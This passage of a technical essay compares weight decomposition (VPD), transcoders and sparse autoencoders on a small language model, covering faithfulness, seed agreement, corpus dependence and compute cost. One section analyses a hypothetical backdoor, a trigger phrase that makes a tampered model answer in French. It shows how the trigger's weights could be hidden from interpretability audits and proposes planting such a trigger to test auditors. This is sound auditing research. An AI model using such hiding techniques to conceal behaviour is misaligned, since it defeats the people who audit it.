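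The largest gap is in the MLPs, where many subcomponents contribute to the same neurons. A neuron's response to two contributions together can differ from the sum of its responses to each. The team roughly estimated these interactions from how often pairs of subcomponents are important together and how strongly they connect to the same neurons. Most pairs interacted little, but a few subcomponents interacted with almost everything. The team considers this encouraging but very preliminary, because the estimate does not measure the effect on the output.

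VPD's losses are also limited because they reward a short description of the weights used on each token, while the goal is a short description of what the model does with those weights. Two equally large sets of subcomponents could take part in computations of very different complexity. The team calls its measure a proxy and says that finding a general measure of computational simplicity remains an open problem.

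The method for joining subcomponents into larger mechanisms is also unfinished. VPD clusters subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token position, so it misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions. For example, a query and a key that work together may never be important on the same token. The researchers did little tuning of this step and mostly interpreted individual subcomponents.

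In its announcement, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team calls parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use on models people care about. Trying it is reasonable, since the results show that VPD produces parts with specific, testable effects. But the team expects deeper models to need more search steps, and even in a four-layer model, a longer search still finds masks that destroy the output.

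## End-to-end transcoders and weight decomposition compared on one model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares VPD with transcoders that the VPD team trained on the same 67-million-parameter model. The team reports several results that count against VPD and has released its code and training logs, but it also developed VPD, chose the tests, and had far more practice tuning VPD than tuning transcoders.

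A transcoder is closely related to an SAE. An SAE rewrites an activation, while a transcoder reads the input $x$ of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

$$T(x)=D^{\top}\,\sigma(W_e\,x+b_e)+b_d\;\approx\;\mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. The team used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a batch so that tokens keep $k$ latents on average. They tried values of $k$ from 8 to 64 and dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes only to the output of its own MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads at one layer and can write to several.

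### What counts as one active part

The first comparison used transcoders trained with their usual local loss, the squared error between $T(x)$ and the MLP's true output. The team replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the increase in CE loss. At equal sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder.

"Equal sparsity" is hard to define here because an active part differs in size between methods. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons, which gives the following sizes.

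| One active part | Vectors it consists of | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PLT latent | One to read and one to write, 768 entries each | 1,536 |
| CLT latent that writes to all four layers | One to read and four to write, 768 entries each | 3,840 |
| VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix | One with 768 entries and one with 3,072 | 3,840 |

Suppose each transcoder layer and each VPD matrix has 16 active parts on some token. A PLT then uses 16 latents, or about 25,000 parameters, to reconstruct one MLP. An MLP has two matrices, so VPD uses 32 subcomponents, or about 123,000 parameters. In a CLT whose latents write to every later layer, the last MLP's output is a sum over 64 latents, 16 from each layer. The team therefore counted active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP, and total active parameters. VPD did better on all three measures, including the parameter count, which favours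 it least in the comparison with PLTs.

None of these counts measures how much there is to understand. The contributions of a transcoder's latents are simply added together, but VPD's subcomponents also interact in the MLP's neurons, so an explanation of the output has to cover those interactions too. The counts also leave out how each method chooses its active parts. A transcoder chooses them from $x$ alone, with one matrix, while VPD uses a separate transformer that is eight times the size of the decomposed model and has access to every layer and to later tokens.

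An even more obvious difference is that VPD was trained on the model's output and the transcoders in this comparison were not. When the team trained transcoders on the output's KL divergence, VPD's lead disappeared, even though the transcoders trained on only 500 million tokens and VPD on about 13 billion. In one matched test, PLTs with 16 active latents raised the CE loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. VPD's original lead is therefore better evidence for output losses, which had already helped SAEs on GPT-2 small, than for decomposing weights.

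This comparison omits a simpler baseline. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) prunes the neurons of Gemma 3 4B's own MLPs and passes what remains through a trained linear map. Without the map, pruned neurons were worse than transcoders at reconstructing the MLP's output and at preserving the model's predictions. Adding the map made them better than transcoders at preserving the predictions, although their reconstruction error stayed much higher. Adding further terms to the reconstruction lowered that error without improving the predictions. The same pattern appeared in other models. A sparse replacement can evidently achieve a low output divergence without a learned dictionary or accurate activations, so a good score on this measure is weak evidence that the parts are the right ones.

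### Three ways of inserting a replacement

The VPD team's most informative test asks whether each transcoder imitates its own MLP or whether the four of them have learned to work only as a set. It uses three protocols, which differ in what the transcoders read:

- Error-propagating: all four transcoders are in place, and each reads the residual stream as the earlier ones have left it, including their errors.
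- Clean-input: all four are in place, but each reads the residual stream from a run of the original model.
- Single-layer: only one transcoder is in place, and the other three MLPs are the originals.

If every transcoder reproduced its MLP's output exactly, the protocol would make no difference. The team trained separate transcoders to minimize the KL divergence under each protocol and tested them under all three. The table gives the increase in CE loss for PLTs and VPD.

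| Method | Under its own training protocol | Under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| PLTs trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 error-propagating |
| PLTs trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place |
| VPD | Not trained on any one protocol | 0.32 to 0.42 under all three |

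An increase of 0.18 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 16%, and an increase of 3 divides it by 20. CLTs showed the same pattern as PLTs.

Joint training could produce such failures in two ways. Suppose the first two MLPs add 20 and 30 to some entry of the residual stream. Two transcoders trained with clean inputs could add 45 and 5 instead, because the total is still right and the second transcoder never receives the first one's output. In the error-propagating test it does receive that output, so it gets 45 where it got 20 in training. With error-propagating training, the first transcoder can write a signal into a direction that the original model leaves empty, and the second can learn to read it. With clean inputs that direction is empty, so the signal is lost. The same rerouting can occur in an end-to-end SAE, but here two transcoders can learn it together.

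Unfamiliar inputs probably explain only part of the transcoders' failure in this test. The PLTs trained one layer at a time had also read only clean activations, but they got worse by just 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place, compared with about 3 for the clean-input PLTs. Unlike the clean-input PLTs, they were never trained together, so most of the extra damage probably comes from joint training. This supports the team's view that the transcoders compensate for each other's errors.

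VPD's stability is an advantage over the jointly trained transcoders, but the size of its increase is puzzling. Replacing one MLP should do less harm than replacing four, as it does for the separately trained PLTs, yet VPD's increase is at least 0.32 in both cases. That is also higher than the 0.23 reported for the same decomposition when all 24 matrices, including attention, keep only their subcomponents with nonzero importance. The paper does not explain either figure.

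### Whether the weights or the training deserve the credit

The team gives two reasons for VPD's stability. First, its subcomponents nearly add up to the original matrices, and a masked model keeps the original neurons and nonlinearities, so VPD has much less freedom than a transcoder to learn a new function. Second, each VPD training step masks subcomponents in a random subset of the 24 matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. VPD was therefore trained under conditions much like those of all three protocols, while each transcoder was trained under only one.

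The second reason makes the test less fair than it looks. Only one of the methods was trained on mixtures, so the result cannot show how much of its stability comes from decomposing the weights.

Other work suggests that varied training can achieve a lot without weight decomposition. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* trains sparse transcoders that run beside the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter model and supply the difference made by training on reasoning text. A model with $L$ layers allows $2^L$ mixtures of original and replacement layers, or about 268 million for 28 layers, and the bridging loss samples from a small subset of these. Each training step picks a layer at random, runs the original up to that layer and the replacement from there on, and then repeats this in the opposite order. The loss trains both outputs to match the original's.

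In the adapter tested in most detail, replacing only some layers always changed the output less than replacing all of them, as one would expect if each adapter performed its own layer's function. Without the bridging loss, partial replacements did more damage. The adapters have an easier task than ordinary transcoders, since they model only a change to each MLP and need at most about ten active latents per layer. Still, the result shows that transcoders can learn to tolerate mixtures of original and replaced layers when their training includes them.

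The comparison lacks an experiment that trains ordinary transcoders on a random protocol at each step. Four layers give only 16 mixtures to cover. If these transcoders matched VPD's stability, the training would explain the stability. If they stayed brittle or became much less accurate, that would support the structural explanation.

End-to-end training also seems to have made the transcoders' latents less coherent. The team measured coherence with intruder detection, in which a language model sees several texts that activate a latent or subcomponent and has to pick out the one text that does not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of local transcoders and better than the latents of end-to-end transcoders, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1, which raised the subcomponents' score sharply. That cutoff is defensible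 because dropping the subcomponents below it raises the model's CE loss by only about 0.01. Like other interpretability scores, this one does not measure whether the model uses the latents or subcomponents.

### Does a larger budget produce narrower parts?

Transcoders, like SAEs, are prone to feature splitting as the dictionary grows. VPD's masks should prevent splitting for the same reason they rule out the lookup table. If the weights were split into narrow pieces, the masks would partly restore the pieces marked unimportant on an input, and these would make the output wrong.

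To test this, the team trained VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in the main decomposition. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. The main decomposition's count of 9,972 live subcomponents uses a different threshold. As the total number of subcomponents grew eightfold, the number of live ones stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. In the transcoders, by contrast, nearly every latent stayed live as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 32,000 latents. VPD's live count also plateaued in a smaller language model and in toy models.

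A larger dictionary may have more latents because it finds new features, not because it splits old ones. To check for splitting, the team matched parts across sizes by the directions they write to, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never that similar. Of the latents in the smaller PLT, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one. Of the parts in the smallest VPD decomposition, 2.7% had more than one match in the largest. Other thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar results.

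The 57.0% is good evidence that transcoders split features. The 2.7% is weaker evidence that VPD does not, because two VPD runs have little in common. Even between runs of the same size, the write directions of a subcomponent and its best match have an average cosine similarity of only 0.48. Many subcomponents probably have no match above 0.5, let alone two. A fairer measure would be the share of features or subcomponents with several matches among those with at least one. The plateau in live subcomponents does not have this problem and is the stronger result.

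However, a plateau does not show that VPD settles on the right number of subcomponents. How many stay live depends partly on the penalties on importance, and the researcher chooses how strong those are. SPD, the earlier method, had shown something like splitting when the importance penalty was raised. In the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team traces this to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importances. VPD could also make the opposite error. In the discussion below the announcement, a team member conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. VPD could merge such circuits even if it had plenty of spare capacity.

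### Different seeds, different parts

A method that finds the model's own mechanisms should find the same ones when it starts from different random values. The VPD paper also trained the transcoders with five seeds and measured their agreement as it did for VPD's subcomponents, by averaging the best cosine similarities between runs. The transcoders had dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, with 16 active per token.

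| Parts compared | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Local PLT latents | 0.81 |
| Local CLT latents | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| End-to-end PLT latents | 0.44 |
| End-to-end CLT latents | 0.35 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into larger components | 0.32 |
| VPD whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |

By the figures for single directions, VPD is slightly more consistent than the end-to-end transcoders and much less consistent than the local ones. The figure of 0.28 for whole subcomponents looks worse partly because of how cosines combine. For two rank-one matrices,

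$$\cos\big(uv^{\top},\,u'v'^{\top}\big)=\cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v')$$

so two subcomponents that agree to 0.5 in each direction agree only to 0.25 as matrices. Transcoders would also score lower if the read and write directions of each latent had to match at once.

Some of VPD's disagreement may be harmless for a related reason. If a mechanism spans two dimensions and the model always uses both, VPD can divide it into two perpendicular pieces in any orientation. Rotating the pieces by 45 degrees leaves their sum unchanged, but the cosine between an old piece and a new one can drop to 0.5. Grouping the pieces into full components should remove this kind of difference, but it raised the agreement only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is only mild evidence of more serious disagreement, because the team did little to tune the grouping step.

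An average also doesn't show how the agreement is distributed. A value of 0.5 could mean that every part has a mediocre match, or that half the parts reappear almost exactly and the rest not at all. Paulo and Belrose examined the whole distribution for local SAEs trained on the same text in the same order, with only the initial values differing. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

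The latents fell into two groups, those that closely matched their partners and those that had little in common with them. The figure of 30% shared latents on Llama 3 8B comes from this measure. With about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the share was 42%, and even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE fires on short fragments inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable latents that appear in other runs.

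The share of common latents rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents per token. The 0.81 for local PLTs comes from a small dictionary and might not hold at the dictionary sizes researchers use for large models. It is also an average similarity, so it is not directly comparable with the 30%.

### No unique answer, or too loose a question

These results may mean that there is no single correct decomposition. The VPD team takes this possibility seriously, partly because networks seem easy to train for a similar reason, which is that many settings of their weights work about equally well. They conclude that agreement between seeds is desirable but probably matters less than mechanistic faithfulness. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar view of SAEs, whose features they call a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list. Their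 mathematical explanation, however, is only that the training loss has many local optima and different starting points lead to different ones, which would happen even if the model did have one true set of features.

On the other reading, the model has a definite set of mechanisms, but the training objectives don't constrain training enough to identify them. The drop from 0.81 to 0.44 between local and end-to-end PLTs fits this reading better. Both kinds of PLT were trained on the same model, and so on the same mechanisms, with dictionaries of the same size. Only the loss differs, and the output loss leaves directions free that the local loss fixes. The end-to-end PLTs in this table were trained one layer at a time, so cooperation between layers cannot have caused the drop.

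Local transcoders, like the downstream SAEs on GPT-2, may agree partly because they reproduce the same patterns in the activations, so the 0.81 doesn't prove success either.

For VPD, the looser objective is currently the more likely explanation, because the decomposition does not yet meet its own standard of mechanistic faithfulness. A 160-step search finds combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents that destroy the model's output. Differences between five runs that all fall short of this standard do not show that several fully faithful decompositions exist. If the objective is at fault, seeds should agree more as researchers improve the adversarial search. The case against a unique decomposition would be much stronger if five runs all resisted such searches, predicted the effects of the same interventions equally well, and still divided the weights differently.

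## What each method still takes from its training text

The five VPD runs used the same text but different seeds, and they produced different subcomponents. Changing the text could make the subcomponents differ more. The training objectives give some idea of how much, because all but a few of their terms are averages over the corpus.

### Terms that need text and terms that do not

| Method | Terms averaged over the corpus | Terms and rules that need no text |
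|---|---|---|
| Local SAE | Squared error of the activations; sparsity penalty | Dictionary rows have length one |
| End-to-end SAE | KL divergence of the output; sparsity penalty; squared error at later layers (optional) | Dictionary rows have length one |
| APD | Output error with only the selected components; simplicity penalty on the selected components | Parameter-faithfulness |
| SPD | Output error under random masks, in all layers and in one layer at a time; importance penalty | Parameter-faithfulness; subcomponents have rank one |
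| VPD | Output error under random masks and under adversarial masks; importance penalty; frequency penalty | Δ penalty; subcomponents have rank one; Δ has importance zero |

The length-one rule fixes only the scale of an SAE's directions. Where they point depends on the training text and the random starting values. With end-to-end training, it also depends on the model's weights, because the training takes into account how sensitive the output is to each direction. But it measures that sensitivity only at activations the training text produces.

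Parameter-faithfulness is the only kind of loss term in the table that needs no text. (The Δ penalty is VPD's version of it.) Anyone with the weights could compute it without running the model. But it only constrains what the subcomponents add up to. If the write directions are the columns of $U$ and the read directions are the columns of $V$, the sum is $UV^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

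$$UV^{\top}=(UR)(R^{-1}V^{\top})$$

so every choice of $R$ gives a different set of subcomponents with the same sum and the same loss. The corpus terms have to choose among them.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Δ penalty contributed about 24.0 of VPD's final total loss of 24.6, and all the corpus terms together contributed about 0.6. The Δ penalty doesn't depend on text, so almost all of the loss is text-free by size. But the penalty also doesn't depend on how the weights are divided, and that division is the result researchers want.

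The definition of SPD's target also depends on the training text. Bushnaq and colleagues define minimality as using as few components as possible on any input in the training dataset, so replacing the dataset changes the target, even if the optimiser works perfectly.

### Coverage, weighting and data structure

| Method | Coverage: what happens to a mechanism the corpus never uses | Weighting: what earns a feature or mechanism its own part | Data structure: how patterns in the text shape the parts |
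|---|---|---|---|
| Local SAE | It gets no latent | Frequency and size of the activation | Patterns the model never uses can get latents |
| End-to-end SAE | It gets no latent | Frequency and effect on the output | Patterns with no effect on the output tend to drop out, but text still influences how latents group the rest |
| APD | Its weights stay in the sum, probably in components that no input selects | Effect on the output, compared with other components in the batch | The parts must add up to the weights, but inputs influence where the divisions fall |
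| SPD | Its weights stay in the sum, with nothing to separate them | Effect on the output, set against the importance penalty | As for APD, and random masks exclude some false divisions |
| VPD | As for SPD | As for SPD, with a higher cost for frequent use | As for SPD, and adversarial masks exclude more false divisions |

Frequency matters in an SAE largely because there are too few latents for everything. In the earlier example of an end-to-end SAE with a single latent, the latent switched from one direction to another when the second became common enough. VPD seems to have room to spare, since adding subcomponents did not increase the number in use. Suppose a mechanism acts on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and leaving it out would raise the KL divergence by $K$ on each of them. If marking it important costs $\lambda$ per use, doing so changes the average loss by

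$$f(\lambda-K)$$

The sign does not depend on $f$, so a rare mechanism is worth marking as important whenever $K$ exceeds $\lambda$.

The coefficients in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* give a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.0003 for a subcomponent that is important once in a batch of 32,768 tokens, and roughly 0.0012 for one that is important a thousand times. The frequency penalty penalises common subcomponents more per use, so in this respect VPD slightly favours rare ones.

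Frequency still affects VPD in other ways. A mechanism that acts once in 100 million tokens would act about 130 times in the 13-billion-token training run, which may be too few for training to isolate it. Even if training did isolate it, the researchers might miss it, because a subcomponent that rare would fall below their threshold for counting as live. They also generated written labels for only the 10,000 subcomponents that fire most often, reasoning that rarer ones supply too few examples for a reliable label.

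A rare job may also stay merged with a common one. In the earlier example, a subcomponent did two unrelated jobs, each on 1,000 tokens of a batch, and splitting it lowered the frequency loss by about 2,000 units before averaging. If one job occurs on 1,990 tokens and the other on 10, splitting lowers the loss by only about 90. The incentive to separate them would be much stronger if the second job were more common in the corpus.

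Weight decomposition has a clearer advantage on data structure. Take the layer with blue and red squares and circles, and call the directions for the two colours $b$ and $r$ and those for the two shapes $s$ and $c$. An SAE's encoder has a threshold, so a latent can fire on $b+s$, a blue square, and on nothing else. A VPD subcomponent reads the activation through a plain dot product with $v$, and

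$$v\cdot(b+s)=v\cdot(b+c)+v\cdot(r+s)-v\cdot(r+c)$$

If $v$ gives zero on the other three combinations, it also gives zero on blue squares, so no subcomponent can respond only to blue squares. The importance network could still mark a subcomponent as important only on blue squares, but that subcomponent's weights would also act on other inputs, and the masks would tend to reveal the error.

An end-to-end SAE lacks this protection. A dictionary with four latents for the combinations can reconstruct the activation as well as one with four latents for the separate colours and shapes, in which case both give the same KL divergence. Training then favours the dictionary with the lower sparsity penalty, which depends on which combinations the corpus contains.

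The protection applies only to linearly dependent combinations, like these four. When inputs are sparse and linearly independent, SPD can give each input its own piece of a matrix, as it did in the toy models.

### A trigger phrase that never appears in the corpus

Suppose someone has tampered with a chat model so that it answers in French whenever a prompt contains "violet lighthouse Tuesday". The three words are ordinary but never occur together in the corpus. The predictions below about what each method would do with this mechanism are inferred from its objective, not taken from reported results.

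Let the mechanism have two halves. In an early layer, a neuron detects the phrase and writes to a direction $t$ of the residual stream that nothing else uses. In a later layer, a matrix reads $t$ and pushes the output towards French. If that matrix also reads two common directions, $e_1$ and $e_2$, it is

$$W=p_1e_1^{\top}+p_2e_2^{\top}+q\,t^{\top}$$

where $q$ is the push towards French. All three input directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

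None of the activations used to train a local SAE between the two halves has a component along $t$. A latent for $t$ would never reduce the squared error, so none forms. When the phrase does appear, the reconstruction leaves out $t$, so the model with the SAE spliced in probably answers in English.

An end-to-end SAE does the same, even though the output is highly sensitive to $t$. A latent's benefit is its frequency times a factor that grows with sensitivity, and here the frequency is zero. Training may even make the SAE avoid writing along $t$, because doing so on ordinary text would produce French.

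APD, SPD and VPD can't drop $q\,t^{\top}$ so easily, because the parts have to add up to $W$. APD's simplicity penalty applies to the singular values of the selected components. A component $p_1(e_1+t)^{\top}$ has a singular value $\sqrt2$ times as large as that of $p_1e_1^{\top}$, so it adds more to the penalty every time an input selects it. The penalty should therefore push the trigger's weights into components that no input selects. It doesn't apply to those components, so the trigger's weights may share one with other unused weights.

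VPD can put them in three places. One is the Δ-component, but the penalty discourages this. With the published coefficient, a rank-one piece of length 1 in Δ adds about 0.35 to the loss, more than half the total of all the corpus terms at the end of training. A large mechanism is therefore more likely to end up in the subcomponents.

It could go into subcomponents that are never important, at no cost. Or it could go into subcomponents that are important for something else, because VPD, like SPD, penalises the importances and not the size of the weights. For example, these three pieces also add up to $W$:

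$$p_1(e_1+t)^{\top},\qquad p_2(e_2-t)^{\top},\qquad (q-p_1+p_2)\,t^{\top}$$

The dot product with $t$ is zero on every text in the corpus, so these pieces behave there exactly like $p_1e_1^{\top}$, $p_2e_2^{\top}$ and $q\,t^{\top}$ under every mask. Both divisions meet the standard of mechanistic faithfulness on the corpus, and every term of the loss is the same for both.

The two divisions can give different outputs when the trigger is present. Suppose the activation is $e_1+5t$, for which $W$ gives $p_1+5q$. If the importance network still assigns the last piece zero importance and a mask removes it, the tidy division gives $p_1$, the ordinary English answer. The mixed division gives $6p_1-5p_2$, which matches neither the original model's output nor its normal behaviour. Anyone studying the first mixed piece on the corpus would conclude that it reads only $e_1$.

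Training would also produce mixed pieces by default. The reconstruction losses change a read direction $v_c$ only along the activations it receives, so on this corpus they never change its component along $t$. Only the Δ penalty changes that component, and any arrangement with the right sum satisfies it. VPD begins with 400 steps on that penalty alone, before it uses any text, so the trigger's weights probably start out spread over many subcomponents.

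In a real model, activations on ordinary text probably vary at least slightly in every direction of the residual stream. The corpus terms would then constrain $t$ weakly, rather than not at all as in the example.

The half that detects the phrase behaves differently, because it reads familiar words. Suppose each word adds 1 to the neuron's input and the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. Two of the words leave it at zero, and all three give 1. The corpus terms provide little reason to keep the weights into this neuron, but parameter-faithfulness keeps them in the sum. A subcomponent that already reads "violet" in ordinary text may well carry that word's connection to the trigger neuron too. If this holds for all three words, their subcomponents are already important when the whole phrase appears, so the neuron fires as it does in the original model. The decomposition reproduces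 the detector correctly, but each subcomponent's label would describe only its own word, and none would suggest a hidden rule.

An auditor might subtract every live subcomponent from a matrix and look at what remains. A large remainder would mean that the model has weights the corpus doesn't use, but even if the remainder is small, the live subcomponents could contain a hidden rule.

If the auditor also has the model from before the tampering, they could do better by applying VPD to the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, an approach that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* proposes. The hidden rule would make up a large part of that change, which is small compared with the full weights. Separating the rule from the other effects of fine-tuning would still require text that uses it.

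### Importances on unfamiliar text

VPD's subcomponents do not change with the input, but the claim that only some of them matter on a given text comes from the importance network, which was trained on the same Pile text. The network takes in 27,648 numbers per token, and unfamiliar text can produce combinations of these numbers that never occurred in training, so its outputs there are extrapolations. If a subcomponent was unimportant on every training token, the network will most likely predict zero importance for it on unfamiliar text too, because training rewarded that prediction each time.

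SPD's simpler importance networks, which each take a single dot product as input, have the same problem. If the dot product stayed between −1 and 1 during training, nothing in training determines what the importance should be when it is 5.

Researchers can at least check the importance network's predictions on new text without labels, by masking the model according to those predictions and comparing its output with the original model's. A large KL divergence means that the importances, the subcomponents or both are wrong for this text. The same check works for an SAE if researchers splice in its reconstruction. In the trigger example, both checks would probably detect a problem on a prompt that contains the phrase, but they wouldn't help an auditor who never tries it.

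The single-prompt method in the VPD case studies adjusts only the importances, but it can correct some errors. If the network marks too many subcomponents as important, the method can remove the extra ones. It can also raise an importance that is too low, if it is above zero.

The method can't bring back a subcomponent that the network rated exactly zero, because it keeps those ratings at zero throughout. It also always treats the Δ-component as unimportant. On the trigger prompt, it would therefore leave out any subcomponent that the network had missed. This failure might not be clear from the output, because the method gives excluded subcomponents random masks that leave half of each in place on average, and half of the push towards French could be enough to produce French.

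If the method were changed so that every subcomponent was eligible, it could find a set that reproduces the French answer. But if the trigger's weights were mixed with others, the set would include the mixed subcomponents whole, and removing them from the model would damage other behaviour. Fixing this requires training the subcomponents themselves on text that contains the phrase, so the auditor would already need to have found the phrase.

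### Whether explanations in terms of weights extrapolate better

One argument for decomposing weights is that the results should carry over to new text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists practical problems with methods such as transcoders, including that it is hard to predict how the model will behave on text unlike the text studied, because these methods replace the model's layers with functions of a different form.

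The detector neuron never fires on the training corpus, so a transcoder trained there to replace the early MLP has no examples from which to learn to produce $t$ when all three words occur. VPD keeps the original neuron and the sum of the original weights, so the detector can still work. An SAE placed before the MLP can also preserve the detector, because the MLP stays in the model. But if the SAE shrinks each word's signal by a third or more, the neuron's input no longer reaches the threshold.

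The advantage is smaller for explanations than for weights. All the subcomponents together with Δ reproduce the original model on any text, but the full set explains the model no better than the original weights do. To explain the model, we need to know which few subcomponents matter and what each one does. The importance network identifies the ones that matter, and people or language models interpret them by reading passages from the corpus. Both steps can fail on new text, just as the GPT-2 latent for islands turned out to fire on nested indentation in code.

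The lookup-table argument doesn't resolve this either, because the requirement that rules out lookup tables covers only the inputs in the corpus. The mixed pieces above meet that requirement on those inputs but still misdescribe the trigger.

The published experiments provide only indirect evidence. VPD's error changed less than the transcoders' when the researchers altered how the replacements were inserted. This changed the activations reaching each replacement but not the kind of text, and VPD had trained on a mixture of such conditions. In the two-sentence decomposition of GPT-2, removing the subcomponents for a sport had little effect on 100 other factual sentences, which is modest evidence that interventions can stay specific outside the corpus. But the effect of the removal did not extend to the same fact asked the other way round.

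Researchers could test the extrapolation claim directly by writing down predictions from one corpus and checking them on another. For example, they might predict from ordinary prose that removing a certain subcomponent makes the model worse at closing brackets, then check this on computer code. They would do the same with a transcoder's latents and count how often each kind of prediction came true. The claim is plausible for the weights, but whether the explanations also extrapolate is still largely untested.

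### An experiment that changes only the corpus

Researchers have changed the training corpus for local SAEs, most clearly in the refusal study, but the main experiments on the newer methods do not isolate the effect of the corpus. Braun and colleagues varied the loss, layer, dictionary size, number of training passages and seed of their GPT-2 SAEs, but not the source of the text. The VPD team varied the seed and the number of subcomponents, but those runs all decomposed the same model using the Pile.

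Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories, and the VPD team also decomposed a two-layer model trained on SimpleStories, a collection of synthetic stories. The VPD team found cleaner subcomponents and attribution graphs in the SimpleStories model than in the Pile model. The SimpleStories model was smaller, was trained on simpler text, and had learned less varied behaviour, any of which could explain the result.

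Even the length of the training passages may matter. Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom, cited by Braun and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on passages of one length did not generalise to activations from longer passages.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also suggests decomposing a model on only a subset of its data, which would recover just the subcomponents relevant to that subset and might take much less computation. This approach would make use of the fact that the result depends on the text. If subcomponents belong to the model, those found by decomposing it on computer code should reappear among those found by decomposing it on all its data, which researchers could test.

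A full test would take one model and two corpora. The 67-million-parameter model would be suitable, with prose from the Pile as corpus A and code and scientific papers as corpus B, so that the model has trained on both. Researchers would then:

1. train a local SAE, an end-to-end SAE and a VPD decomposition on each corpus, with the same number of tokens for A as for B;
2. repeat each with several random seeds, keeping the order of the text fixed;
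3. tune the penalties so that, for each method, the versions from A and B have the same L0 on a third corpus, C, such as legal text;
4. run all the comparisons on C, so that neither version has the advantage of familiar text.

The comparison needs to match L0 on C because sparsity depends on the text used to measure it, as it did in the refusal study. It should also include transcoders trained on the output, since VPD differs from a local SAE in both its loss and what it decomposes.

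The seeds provide a baseline. Let $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BB}$ be the average agreement between runs on the same corpus, $S_{AB}$ the agreement between runs on different corpora, and $S_0$ the agreement expected by chance. The share of agreement that survives the change of corpus is

$$\rho=\frac{S_{AB}-S_0}{\tfrac12(S_{AA}+S_{BB})-S_0}$$

VPD's write directions agreed at 0.48 across seeds, compared with 0.13 before training. Local per-layer transcoders agreed at 0.81 across seeds. As an invented example, if agreement across corpora were 0.40 for VPD and 0.50 for the transcoders, $\rho$ would be about 0.77 for VPD and 0.54 for the transcoders, taking 0.13 as the chance level for both. Comparing only the cross-corpus figures would make the transcoders look better, although they would have lost much more of their agreement to the change of text.

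Researchers should compare more than the directions of the parts, because if a method's parts hardly agree between seeds, changing the training text can't reduce that agreement much. They should also compare which tokens in C activate each part, and how well each version preserves the model's output on C. They should then remove the matching parts from two versions and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way.

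Researchers could also plant a mechanism and look for it. They could use a rank-one adapter to train the model on a hidden rule like the one above, so that the exact change to the weights is known. Corpus A would contain the trigger phrase, corpus B would not, and corpus C would contain it for testing. If the reasoning above is right, the SAEs trained on B will have no latent for the trigger, and VPD trained on B will keep the planted weights but spread them over several subcomponents. If VPD trained on B isolated the planted weights anyway, the reasoning would be wrong, and the case for decomposing weights would be much stronger.

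The outcome for ordinary mechanisms is harder to predict. If $\rho$ were close to 1 for VPD and much lower for transcoders trained on the output, that would be good evidence that decomposing the weights reduces dependence on the corpus. If $\rho$ were equally high for both, the output loss would be the main reason for the reduced dependence. A low $\rho$ for VPD would mean that its subcomponents describe how the model's weights are used on one corpus, and that anyone reporting a decomposition should name the corpus as well as the model.

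## What the methods cost in computation, memory and scale

A test that changes only the corpus would need at least four VPD runs, with two seeds on each of two corpora. Each run takes roughly four times as much computation as training the 67-million-parameter model. The computation required therefore limits which questions researchers can investigate, as well as how large a model they can study.

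### One training step on a four-layer model

Counting multiplications gives a rough comparison of how much computation the methods need. A forward pass uses each weight in about one multiplication per token. Passing gradients back through a weight matrix takes about as many multiplications as the forward pass through it. If the matrix's own weights are being trained, computing their gradients takes about as many again.

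The table applies this rule to VPD's target model. The model's 24 decomposed matrices hold 28 million weights in total, and its output matrix holds another 39 million. The SAE sits halfway through the model and has 32,000 latents, the same number as the larger transcoders trained on that model. All figures are estimates, in millions of multiplications per token.

| Part of the step | Local SAE | End-to-end SAE | VPD |
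|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, forward | 0 (stored activations) | 70 | 70 |
| SAE, forward and backward | 120 | 120 | – |
| Later layers, forward and backward | – | 110 | – |
| Importance network, forward and backward | – | – | 1,560 |
| Two passes that only update the masks | – | – | 750 |
| One random and one adversarial training pass | – | – | 990 |
| Total | 120 | 300 | 3,370 |

VPD updates its adversarial masks three times per step. Two of the updates need their own passes, and the other uses the same backward pass that trains the subcomponents. Every masked pass multiplies by the subcomponents' 121 million parameters, and also by the Δ-components and the output matrix.

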